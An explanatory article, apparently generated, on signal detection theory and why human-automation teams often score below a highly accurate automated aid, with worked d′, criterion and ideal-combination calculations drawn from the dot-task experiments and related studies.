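# Why human-automation teams can perform worse than the automation alone in signal detection tasks

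## How a person and an automated aid share a detection task

In a signal detection task, a person or a machine has to give a yes-or-no answer from uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, a bag holds a weapon, or an interviewee is lying. In many workplaces, the person now has an automated aid that makes the same judgement and displays its answer. Both make mistakes, and together they often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of random blue and orange dots and asked which colour dominated. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time when they saw an aid's answer before each image. The aid was right 93% of the time, and the experimenters had told the participants so. A participant who always copied the aid could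 have expected to score about three percentage points above the aided average.

### The signal detection picture

The theory behind these measurements grew out of work on radar and communications equipment in the first half of the twentieth century. According to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, psychologists adopted it in the 1950s and 60s because older ideas about fixed thresholds could not explain how people detect very faint stimuli.

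Signal detection theory divides trials into signal trials, where the thing to be detected is present, and noise trials, where it is absent. In the dot task, we can call the orange images signal and the blue ones noise. The theory treats the observer's evidence on each trial as a single number, such as how orange the image looks. This number varies even among images of the same kind, so each kind of trial has its own bell curve of evidence values. Values are higher on average for signal trials, but the two curves overlap, so a middling value could come from either. The observer therefore needs a cutoff, and answers "signal" above it and "noise" below it.

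Each trial has four possible outcomes. Answering "signal" is a hit on a signal trial and a false alarm on a noise trial. Answering "noise" is a miss on a signal trial and a correct rejection on a noise trial. Two rates summarize all four outcomes. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials answered "signal", and the false alarm rate F is the share of noise trials answered "signal".

Bartlett and McCarley programmed their aid to follow this model. The computer drew a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5 for an orange image or −1.5 for a blue one. It displayed "orange" if the number was above zero and "blue" if it was below. The number falls on the wrong side of zero about 7% of the time for either colour, which gives the aid its 93% accuracy.

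The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′. For the aid it is 3. Nobody can look inside a person's head and measure that distance directly, but if both curves are normal and equally wide, the two rates are enough to recover it:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A d′ of 0 is guessing. The position of the cutoff, the criterion c, comes from the same two rates:

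c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A cutoff midway between the curves gives c = 0. Negative values mean a readiness to answer "signal", positive values a reluctance.

Two indices are useful because an observer can change one without the other. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff in the middle scores 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If the observer lowers the cutoff by half a standard deviation, hits rise to 93% and false alarms to 31%. This changes c from 0 to −0.5, but d′ is still 2 because the observer is no better at telling orange from blue.

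Proportion correct, the share of all trials with the right answer, mixes the two together and adds a third ingredient, the share p of trials that contain a signal:

PC = p·H + (1 − p)·(1 − F)

Lowering the cutoff in this way reduces the person's accuracy from 84% to 81% when signals appear on half the trials, but raises it from 84% to 91% when they appear on nine trials in ten.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, single out two advantages of the framework. It measures accuracy and bias independently, and it applies equally to a human, a machine, or the two jointly. The second of these matters most here. One can treat the pair as a single detector, take its final answers, and compute H, F, d′ and c exactly as for either member. For the dot task this gives:

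| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Proportion correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Aid alone | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Person with aid | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 0 |

Bartlett and McCarley report the average human and team rates. The other columns are calculated from the formulas, assuming the two colours are equally common. The d′ values are approximate because d′ computed from average rates differs slightly from the average of individual d′ values. The criterion is nearly the same in each row, so the team differs from the aid here mainly in sensitivity.

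### Who sees the evidence and who decides

Usually the aid gives a verdict, the person examines the same case, and the person makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI and found that a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Söffker and Shyshova, in *Reliability or Ethics*, attribute this practice to legal, safety and moral reasons, and question whether it still makes sense to give a less reliable decision-maker authority over a reliable one.

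Some aids give binary advice, a yes or no, and others give graded advice, which also indicates how strong the evidence is. The advice may come before the person sees the case or at the same time. In a control room or on a flight deck, the person may not look closely until an alarm goes off.

Tasks also vary in how far the person and the aid rely on the same information, which matters because the more their errors coincide, the less either can correct the other. In the dot task, participants were told that the aid tested the chemistry of a mineral sample while they judged its colour by eye. The aid's errors were in fact drawn at random, regardless of how hard each image was. A radiologist and an image classifier, by contrast, read the same scan, and both may well miss a faint tumour.

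### Three comparisons

Whether a team "works" depends on what one compares it with, and people often slide between three different comparisons.

The comparison most favourable to the team is with the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on this baseline "human augmentation". Measuring it makes sense where law or ethics rules out full automation, since the only choice then is whether to give the person the aid.

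A team can easily pass that test and still perform worse than the aid alone, which is called a shortfall. Many studies instead use the better of the two members as the baseline, and use the word "synergy" only when the team outperforms that member. If the aid is the better member, as in the dot task, the two baselines are the same.

The most demanding benchmark for a team is the best performance the person and the aid could achieve together. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, worked out how well an ideal group of detectors performs, based on the number of detectors, their individual sensitivities and the correlations between their observations. The ideal team generally outperforms both of its members because a person's evidence rarely just duplicates the aid's. A team can therefore beat the aid and still fall short of the ideal, and its efficiency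 is how close it comes to that ideal.

The same data can look like a success or a failure depending on the benchmark. When Bartlett and McCarley pooled their three dot experiments, aided participants had a d′ 0.54 above their own unaided level, but 0.29 below the level they would have reached by leaving every decision to whichever was more sensitive, the person or the aid, and 1.00 below the statistical ideal.

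The first two comparisons also give different results well beyond this laboratory task. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between conditions in standard deviations. Teams outperformed humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better member, human or AI, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.54 when the AI was the better member, whereas teams gained 0.46 when the human was better. These separate results are more informative than the average, which depends on how many studies of each kind there were. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also cautions that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23 alone.

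The pattern has since reappeared with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, screen and code 420 papers on generative AI. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 below the better member. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. This is supporting evidence at best, since the paper's checks on the agents were small and many of the tasks were nothing like signal detection. It still gives some reason to doubt that the 2024 result was an artefact of older software.

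### Disuse and misuse

The standard vocabulary for poor use of an aid comes from Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance: the operator follows the automation more than its accuracy warrants, and may stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, following it less than its accuracy warrants. (They had a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a job without regard to what that does to the people left in it.)

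Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, and much of the false alarm problem to designers who forget how rare the signal is. Suppose an aid as good as the one in the dot task screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 contain a signal. It will catch about 9 of them and raise about 66 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eight is real. An operator who learns to dismiss the alarms is responding to the fact that most of them are false, even though the aid's d′ is still 3.

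*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, notes that operators often both misuse and disuse automation, and that the same person can follow an aid's mistakes on some trials and reject its correct verdicts on others. Misuse alone cannot put the pair's score below the aid's. Someone who copies the aid on every trial loses the chance to improve on it, but gets the same score. The pair gets fewer correct answers than the aid only if the person overrules it and changes more right verdicts to wrong than wrong ones to right.

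### From combined detectors to highly accurate AI

In 1964, Pollack and Madans considered very simple rules for combining the reports of two detectors, such as counting a signal as present if either detector reports it, or only if both do. Bartlett and McCarley recount that people working with automation were less sensitive than they would have been if they had followed even these rules.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), one of two papers from that year that shaped much of the later work, deals with automated factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an alarm alerts an operator who then checks the data. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and operator as one detection system, with each monitoring a noisy channel partially correlated with the other's. Designers usually set an alarm's cutoff to give the best hit and false alarm rates for the alarm itself,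 but the analysis showed that this setting is not the best one for the pair. This makes sense because the setting would be best if the alarm's output were final, whereas in the real system the operator checks the data. A single false alarm may only lead to an unneeded check, but repeated false alarms use up attention that the operator needs elsewhere. Sorkin and Woods concluded that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

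In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model, which became the usual account of how a person uses binary advice. In this model, the person keeps a separate cutoff for each of the aid's verdicts. Later work mostly kept the model but found that people set their cutoffs poorly. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarizes the earlier findings as a "sluggish" version of the strategy, in which people move their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough.

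For a long time, however, the more prominent concern was that people would trust flawed systems too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives examples from that period: faulty advice led experienced pilots into dangerous decisions in simulated icing conditions, and wrong output from a detection aid led radiologists to miss cancers. Aids later improved, and in one study of lung cancer on CT scans that the article cites, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. With an aid that accurate, the main problem is doctors disagreeing with the AI when it is right. Researchers can detect the resulting loss of accuracy only if they score the AI alone as well as the doctor.

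Theory gives some reason to expect the problem to grow as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares an ideal decision-maker with one who commits correlation neglect, treating the AI's information and their own as separate evidence when the two partly overlap. The ideal decision-maker always adds something, however capable the AI becomes, so automating the decision is never the better choice. An assisted person who neglects the overlap does worse than the AI alone once the AI's capability passes a certain level. That level is somewhat above the person's own ability when the overlap is moderate, and equal to it when the overlap is severe.

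## How d′ and proportion correct show that a team falls short

To find out whether a team falls short of its aid, one counts the hits and false alarms of each and compares them. In the dot task, each participant judged 100 images alone and another 100 with the aid. If half the images in each block were orange (signal) and half blue (noise), the average rates that Bartlett and McCarley report correspond to these counts:

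| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 41 | 9 | 7 | 43 |
| Person with aid | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Aid alone | 46.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 46.7 |

The aid's counts are fractions because they are what its settings produce on average.

The team's 45 hits in 50 signal trials give a hit rate of 0.90, and its 5 false alarms in 50 noise trials give a false alarm rate of 0.10. The z values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the team's d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. The same steps give 0.92 − (−1.08) = 2.00 for the person alone and 1.50 − (−1.50) = 3.00 for the aid. The team's d′ is therefore 0.44 lower than the aid's. The team got 90 of 100 trials right, so its proportion correct (PC) is 0.90, which is 0.033 lower than the aid's 0.933.

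The team had a lower hit rate than the aid and a higher false-alarm rate, so it would perform worse than the aid however common signals were and however serious each kind of error was. Comparing these rates is a useful first check because it doesn't depend on any assumption about bell curves.

For anyone repeating the calculation, a tutorial such as Stanislaw and Todorov's (1999) *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* is a good source for the formulas. The accepted manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley misprints a minus sign between the two z values in its general formula for c, which would give the unbiased aid a c of −1.5. It also omits the squares from the formula for the ideal combination of person and aid. Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia article, *Signal Detection Theory*, leaves out the minus sign in front of c, which makes a bias toward answering "signal" look like a bias against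 it.

### How the two measures are related

Given a detector's d′ and cutoff, one can work backwards to its hit and false alarm rates. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement on aided detection, uses these expressions:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ is the reverse of z: it turns a position on the standard normal curve into the proportion of the curve below that point. With the cutoff in the middle, c is 0, and the hit rate and the correct rejection rate both equal Φ(d′/2). So for an unbiased detector with equally wide curves and equally common signals and noise,

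PC = Φ(d′/2)

Entering d′ values of 2.00, 2.56 and 3.00 gives PC values of 0.84, 0.90 and 0.933, the same as those from the counts. Under these conditions, d′ and PC always rank a team and an aid in the same order.

The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare because proportion correct does not rise linearly with d′. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 adds about nine percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only about four. A given shortfall in d′ therefore reduces proportion correct by less when the aid is very good.

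When signals and noise are equally common, a detector whose cutoff is off centre has a proportion correct below Φ(d′/2). Wixted describes two people with a d′ of about 2.0 in a memory test for faces. One is unbiased and is right 84% of the time, while the other calls half of the new faces "old" and is right 74% of the time.

### When d′ and proportion correct disagree

The same thing can happen to a team. Suppose it answers "signal" whenever either member does. The literature calls this rule NN, for no/no, because the team answers "noise" only if both members say no. If the person and the aid err independently, the team misses a signal only when both miss it, and avoids a false alarm only when both avoid one:

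H = 1 − (1 − 0.82)(1 − 0.933) = 0.988

F = 1 − (1 − 0.14)(1 − 0.067) = 0.197

This gives a d′ of about 3.1, slightly above the aid's 3.0. But PC is about 0.895, well below the aid's 0.933 and a little below what participants achieved. The team catches nearly every signal but raises a false alarm on one noise trial in five, so its c is about −0.7.

The team's higher d′ does not mean that it would outperform the aid if it were stricter. A single detector with a d′ of 3.1 would have a PC of about 0.94 with its cutoff in the middle, but a team that combines two yes-or-no answers has no combined evidence scale on which to move a cutoff. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2021) calls the team's d′ its "effective" sensitivity, meaning the sensitivity of a single detector that would perform as the pair does. The team can be stricter by answering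 "signal" only when both the person and the aid do, but this gives a PC of only 0.878. To reach 0.94, the person would have to use the evidence differently, for instance by setting their own cutoff according to the aid's answer.

So if signals and noise are equally common and all errors are equally bad, the team that follows the "either" rule falls short despite its higher d′.

### Rare signals and unequal costs

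In the next table, signals are rarer but every hit and false alarm rate stays the same. The figures for the two rules again assume independent errors.

| | H | F | d′ | PC, signals on half the trials | PC, signals on one trial in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.840 | 0.856 |
| Aid alone | 0.933 | 0.067 | 3.0 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Person with aid, as observed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
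| "Signal" if either member answers "signal" | 0.988 | 0.197 | 3.1 | 0.895 | 0.821 |
| "Signal" only if both do | 0.765 | 0.009 | 3.1 | 0.878 | 0.968 |
| Always "noise" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 |

A high PC is weak evidence of skill when signals are rare. When one trial in ten has a signal, the observed team is no more accurate than someone who answers "noise" every time without looking. If only one in a hundred does, that person would be right 99% of the time, a higher PC than any in the table.

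The "both" rule now appears to beat the aid by more than three points, but most of that lead comes from the aid still using the cutoff that would be best if signals and non-signals were equally common. Raising the cutoff to suit the rarer signals would give the aid a PC of 0.966 with the same d′ of 3. A fair comparison of PC lets both sides adapt to how common signals are. Landy reports, in a handbook chapter also called *Signal Detection Theory*, that people typically move their cutoff in the right direction when signals become rarer or more common, but not far enough.

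PC also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Landy gives the example of airport security, where a false alarm means a more careful search and an annoyed passenger, and a miss can mean a bomb on the plane. The rarity of bombs argues for a strict cutoff and the cost of missing one argues for a lenient cutoff. To decide between two detectors in such a case, one has to put a price on each error and calculate the expected cost per case:

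cost = p·(1 − H)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − p)·F·(cost of a false alarm)

In 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a signal, the aid misses about 7 signals and raises about 60 false alarms, while the "either" rule misses about 1 and raises about 178. The "either" rule is better than the aid alone if a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a false alarm, even though its PC is the lowest in the right-hand column. The "both" rule has nearly the same d′ as the "either" rule but misses about 23 of the 100 signals. An airport could not choose among these rules from d′ or PC alone, so a study of such a task needs to report the hit and false alarm rates as well.

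### Averages, corrections and small samples

The shortfall of 0.44 calculated above is larger than the 0.29 that Bartlett and McCarley found between their teams and the better member. Most of the difference is probably because they computed a d′ for each participant and then averaged, whereas the calculation above averages the rates first. If the aid is taken to have a d′ of 3, the better member always has a d′ of at least 3, so the individual team values must have averaged at least about 2.7.

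Averaging participants' hit and false-alarm rates before computing d′ usually gives a lower d′, because z rises more steeply as a rate approaches 1. Suppose one participant has rates of 0.98 and 0.02 with the aid and another has 0.82 and 0.18. Their d′ values are 4.11 and 1.83, which average 2.97, almost equal to the aid's own d′. Their average rates are 0.90 and 0.10, which give a d′ of 2.56, so averaging the rates would create the whole apparent gap between the team and the aid. PC does not have this problem. If everyone does the same number of trials, the average of individual accuracies equals the accuracy of the pooled answers. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling people's data only when they have similar sensitivities and similar biases.

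An individual's d′ has no finite value when their hit rate or false alarm rate is 0 or 1. For example, someone who makes no false alarms in 50 noise trials has a false alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. Two corrections are common. The log-linear correction adds half a trial to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any of them is zero. The 1/(2N) correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate.

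In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) corrections by simulating each condition at least 10,000 times. The log-linear correction always biased d′ downwards, while the 1/(2N) correction could bias it either way. With a true d′ of 3, a false alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the 1/(2N) correction. The errors grew as observers became more willing to answer "signal". At a true d′ of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.95, the 1/(2N) correction gave an average estimate of 0.56.

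Bartlett and McCarley used the log-linear correction. It lowers d′ for the team's counts in the first table from 2.56 to 2.48, and would lower the aid's d′ from 3.00 to 2.87. Correcting only the team widens the gap between team and aid from 0.44 to 0.52, while correcting both narrows it to 0.40. Over many blocks the effect is smaller, because chance variation in the counts tends to push d′ up. It makes sense to apply the same correction to the aid's answers as to a participant's.

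Even without bias, 100 trials are too few to measure one person's d′ precisely. In Hautus's simulations with a true d′ of 3, individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.4, nearly the size of the shortfall. A participant with an estimated d′ of 2.6 when using the aid may well have a true d′ as high as the aid's. When the person and the aid are close in ability, noise also distorts comparisons with the better of the two, because the higher score tends to be an overestimate.

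The aid's score also varies by chance. In the dot task, the computer drew new evidence on every trial, so 93.3% was its long-run accuracy. Over 100 trials, such an aid will usually be right between 88 and 98 times. These differences nearly cancel out across the 108 participants analyzed, but for one person they can easily exceed the average gap of 3.3 points. Scoring the aid on the trials each participant saw removes the problem. This matters more when the aid is a real classifier with a published accuracy, because the researchers may have picked harder or easier cases than those used to measure that accuracy.

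### What a team's d′ can hide

The analysis so far assumes that the signal and noise curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the cutoff changes d′ even though the evidence is no better or worse. For example, if the signal curve is 1.25 times as wide as the noise curve, raising the cutoff by one noise standard deviation increases the calculated d′ by 0.2, so a team that was only more cautious than the person alone would look more sensitive.

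This concern applies to people but not to the simulated aid, whose curves have equal widths by design. *Don't use d′ for visual detection* examined eleven datasets and found that d′ consistently overestimated performance compared with dₐ, an index that allows for unequal widths. The size of the overestimate depended on the observer's cutoff. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot tell from yes-or-no answers whether the widths are equal. Testing this requires confidence ratings, which let researchers trace hit and false alarm rates across several cutoffs. The area under the resulting curve is another measure of sensitivity that does not require equal widths.

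A team has a further complication of its own. If the person follows the contingent criterion model, the team's hit rate is a mixture over two cutoffs:

H = H(aid)·Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + [1 − H(aid)]·Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

Here d′ is the person's own sensitivity, and c₊ and c₋ are the person's cutoffs after the aid responds "signal" and "noise", respectively. The formula for the false alarm rate is the same, except that F(aid) replaces H(aid) and −d′/2 replaces d′/2.

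If a person with a d′ of 2 ignores the dot task's aid and keeps both cutoffs at 0, the team's d′ is also 2. If the person shifts the cutoffs to −0.5 and 0.5, the team's d′ rises to about 2.8, although the person sees the dots no more clearly. A low team d′ may therefore result entirely from where the person puts the two cutoffs, which would look like bias in an unaided observer. It does not show that the aid has distracted or confused the person.

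One can check this by calculating d′ separately for the trials on which the aid answered "signal" and those on which it answered "noise". In this example both values are 2, the person's own sensitivity. The check needs many trials. With 50 noise images and a 93% reliable aid, the aid will wrongly answer "signal" on only three or four of them, and the person's false alarm rate for the "signal" trials has to be calculated from those few images.

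### Leaving participants out

Researchers often drop participants who seem not to have understood the task or not to have tried. Bartlett and McCarley dropped five participants whose d′ without the aid was below 0.5. They found the same pattern of results with those participants included. The cutoff was based only on the unaided block, so it doesn't directly select for good or bad use of the aid.

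If researchers excluded everyone whose aided score was below the aid's, they could never find a shortfall, because scoring below the aid is what a shortfall is. Removing even one person can matter in a small sample, as in a 2026 study of subway screening that dropped a participant. A low aided score may mean that someone wasn't paying attention or that they kept overruling good advice, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. A study that excludes anyone for this reason should at least report the result with them included.

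### When a shortfall is credible

An average gap of 0.29 could still be due to chance in who took part. Bartlett and McCarley assessed this with Bayesian estimation. They started with a very vague prior distribution, which spreads belief over a huge range of possible average gaps, and updated it with the participants' scores. The resulting posterior distribution shows how plausible each average gap is, given the data and the model. They summarized it by its 95% highest density interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability and in which every value is more plausible than any value outside it.

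They called a difference "credible" if this interval excluded zero and "decisive" if more than 99% of the posterior lay on one side of zero. For the three experiments combined, the team scored 0.29 below its better member. The interval for this gap ran from 0.17 to 0.41, and practically all of the posterior was above zero, so the gap was decisive. The interval describes the average participant, so it does not mean that 95% of participants fell short by that much, or that every participant fell short.

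The second and third experiments found nearly the same gap, but only the second counts as credible. The gap was 0.25 in the second experiment, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.44. In the third it was 0.24, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.49, which just missed the threshold. Missing the threshold does not show that the shortfall had gone away, since 97% of the posterior was still above zero.

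## The most a person can add to an aid

The statistical ideal is the highest sensitivity a team can reach, and the dot-task teams fell short of it by 1.00 in d′. It depends on how sensitive the person and the aid each are, how much of its evidence the aid passes on, and how much that evidence overlaps with the person's.

### Sharing all the evidence

Suppose the aid displays the number it drew instead of just a colour, and the person can put a number on their own impression of the image. Both numbers count standard deviations from the midpoint between the signal and noise curves, so positive values favour "signal". Call the person's number X_H and the aid's X_A. The team can then add them up with some pair of weights,

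Z = a_H·X_H + a_A·X_A

and answer "signal" when Z is above zero. On signal trials, X_H is higher by d′H on average than on noise trials, and X_A is higher by d′A, so Z is higher by a_H·d′H + a_A·d′A. If the two numbers vary independently around their averages, Z has a standard deviation of √(a_H² + a_A²). The team's sensitivity is the first quantity divided by the second:

d′ = (a_H·d′H + a_A·d′A) / √(a_H² + a_A²)

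This is largest when each weight is proportional to that member's own sensitivity, which gives

d′ = √(d′H² + d′A²)

Sorkin and Dai (1994) worked out this kind of upper limit for groups of detectors in *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*. Bartlett and McCarley apply it to one person and one aid and call it "optimal weighting". Meyer and Kuchar credit the two-detector formula to Pollack and Madans (1964).

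If a person has a d′ of 2 and an aid has a d′ of 3, the highest d′ the team can reach is √13, or about 3.61. A team that weights both equally reaches (2 + 3)/√2, or about 3.54. With signals on half the trials, the proportion correct is 0.933 for the aid alone, 0.961 with equal weights, and 0.964 with the best weights, so getting the weights exactly right makes little difference here.

The weighting matters more when the person and the aid differ more in sensitivity. Equal weighting does worse than the aid alone if the person's d′ is less than about 41% of the aid's. With the dot-task aid, that means a d′ below 1.24, the level at which a person working alone would be right about 73% of the time. A person below that level still has useful information, but giving their impression the same weight as the aid's reading loses more accuracy than it adds.

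Suppose that on one trial the aid's number is 0.5, leaning towards orange, and the person's is −0.6, leaning towards blue. With equal weights the sum is −0.1 and the team answers "blue", but with weights of 3 for the aid and 2 for the person the sum is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 and the team answers "orange". The weighted numbers are also the logarithms of the odds. The aid's reading alone makes orange about 4.5 times as likely as blue, and the person's impression alone makes blue about 3.3 times as likely as orange. Together they give odds of about 1.35 to 1 in favour of orange. A well-calibrated probability displayed by the aid therefore already includes the weighting of the aid's evidence, and the person only has to combine it with equally well-calibrated odds of their own.

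Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, had eight people judge displays of nine gauges, alone and in groups of two, four, six or seven. Pairs came fairly close to Sorkin and Dai's ideal, but efficiency fell as the groups grew. The groups gave more weight to members who had better information.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that people working with an aid whose d′ was 3 were much less efficient than pairs of people. The aid gave an estimate of its certainty with each verdict, so participants had the information that a human partner would convey by sounding doubtful.

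### When the aid only answers yes or no

With binary advice, an "orange" that barely passed the aid's cutoff looks the same as one that passed it easily. The person can't tell which verdicts are less reliable, and this lowers the best performance the team can reach.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest d′ that a person and an aid can reach together. They assumed that the signal and noise distributions are normal with equal variance, that the person and the aid have independent evidence, and that the person's payoffs match those of the whole system. They let the person set the best possible cutoff for each of the aid's verdicts, then varied the aid's cutoff to find the team's highest d′. A person and an aid who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, compared with 1.41 if the aid shares all its evidence instead of only its verdict. If the person has a d′ of 1 and the aid has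 a d′ of 2, they can reach at most about 2.06, which is only about 0.06 more than the aid alone.

Because there is no simple exact formula for this maximum, Meyer and Kuchar fitted an approximation to their computed values:

d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3·d′H·d′A)

The approximation works well over most of the range but is somewhat too high for the dot task. For a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3, it gives a team d′ of 3.35. The exact expressions in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* give a best hit rate of about 0.949 and a false alarm rate of about 0.051 when the aid is unbiased, which is a d′ of roughly 3.27. The approximation also fails when one member is much weaker than the other. If the person's d′ is less than 0.3 times the aid's, the formula puts the best possible team below the aid alone, which can't be right because the person could always copy the aid.

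In the second of the three dot experiments, the aid displayed only a colour, so participants could not have reached the ideal for fully shared evidence however well they used the advice. For a typical participant, about a third of a d′ unit of the 1.00 gap was out of reach. Most of the gap remains, however, and the lower ceiling probably did not limit their performance, because Bartlett and McCarley found that people did about equally well with graded and binary advice.

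### Little to gain and a lot to lose

The next table converts these ceilings into proportion correct for a person with a d′ of 2, paired with unbiased aids of different quality. It assumes independent evidence and a signal on half the trials.

| Aid's d′ | Aid alone | Best team, binary advice | Best team, all evidence shared | Person ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
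| 3 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.841 |

When the person and a binary aid are equally good, the person can add about six percentage points to the aid's score, and ignoring the aid leaves the team scoring the same as the aid alone. With the dot-task aid, the person can add only about one and a half points, and ignoring the aid lowers the score by about nine. With an aid whose sensitivity (d′) is 4, the person can add about a quarter of a point, and ignoring the aid lowers the score by nearly fourteen.

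This is because a good aid makes few errors for a person to correct and gives many right answers that a person could wrongly overrule. In 1,000 trials, the dot-task aid makes about 67 errors. An ideal partner overrules it only when their own evidence is strong, which happens about 35 times. This corrects about 25 errors and introduces about 10. Someone who ignores the aid disagrees with it about 204 times, correcting 56 errors and introducing 148.

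A person can always match the aid by copying it, but ignoring it even occasionally can put the team behind. Suppose a person uses binary advice perfectly on most trials but ignores it on a random few. With the dot-task aid, the team does worse than the aid alone once the person ignores it on more than about one trial in seven. With an aid whose d′ is 4, ignoring it on one trial in sixty is enough.

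A person probably couldn't be that consistent without a very clear idea of when to disagree. Meyer and Kuchar likewise find that small errors in how much a person trusts the aid can make the team perform worse than its better member, especially when the two differ a lot in sensitivity. Shortfalls should therefore be common wherever the aid is a much better detector than the person, even among people who use it fairly sensibly. This fits the 2024 review, where teams did worse than their better member when that member was the AI, and better when it was the human.

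An aid that is much worse than the person can likewise add little to the person's accuracy. For a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, perfect use of a binary aid that is right 60% of the time would raise accuracy from 0.841 to only about 0.846. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that the two better aids improved people's discrimination but the 60% aid did not. That result is weak evidence that people used the 60% aid badly, because even perfect use would have helped very little.

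### Overlapping evidence

All of the ceilings so far assume independent evidence, but a radiologist and an image classifier reading the same scan will share some of theirs. Let r be the correlation between the person's number and the aid's across trials of the same kind, that is, among signal trials or among noise trials. With all the evidence shared and the best possible weights, the team's sensitivity is then

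d′² = (d1² + d2² − 2r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)

where d1 and d2 are the two members' own sensitivities. When r is 0 this is the earlier formula. For a person at 2 and an aid at 3, a correlation of 0.25 lowers the ceiling from 3.61 to 3.27, which is about what the loss from binary advice does. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 3.06, where the person can add only about a third of a percentage point to the aid's accuracy.

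The gain disappears altogether when r equals the weaker member's d′ divided by the stronger member's. For the dot-task pair that would be a correlation of two thirds. For a person at 1 and an aid at 2 it is 0.5:

d′² = (1 + 4 − 2) / 0.75 = 4

The team's d′ is then 2, the same as the aid's, because the aid's number already includes everything the person's evidence indicates about the signal.

If the correlation is higher still, the ceiling rises again. The best weight for the person's number is then negative, because the number is mainly useful as a measure of the noise that the person and the aid share, and subtracting it removes some of that noise from the aid's reading. To exploit this, a person would have to lean towards "noise" because their own impression leaned towards "signal". A computer combining two sensors could do that, but it is hard to imagine an inspector doing it, so for practical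 purposes a person has nothing to add when the correlation is this high.

Correlation also makes poor weighting more harmful. With independent evidence, the dot-task pair did nearly as well with equal weights as with the best ones. With a correlation of 0.5, equal weighting gives a d′ of 2.89, which is below the aid's 3. An equally weighted team does worse than the aid alone once the correlation passes about 0.39, even though the person still has useful information to add.

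Experiments are consistent with the general direction of the theory. In Hays's experiment, groups were less sensitive when their information was correlated at 0.25 than when it was independent. In an older experiment, a single operator and an automated alarm monitored a system for faults together, and the team's sensitivity also fell as their two sets of information became more dependent on each other.

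A 2022 experiment tested whether people use an aid less skilfully when its evidence overlaps with theirs. Participants did a numerical detection task with and without an aid, and their observations were correlated with the aid's in only one of two conditions. The contingent criterion model described their performance well in both conditions, and the correlation made no difference to how efficiently they used the aid overall. This suggests that people who share evidence with an aid fall about as far short of their best possible performance as people who don't. If efficiency is measured against a ceiling that takes the overlap into account, however, a correlation that lowers the ceiling still reduces the team's sensitivity, even when efficiency stays the same.

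### A proposed general limit

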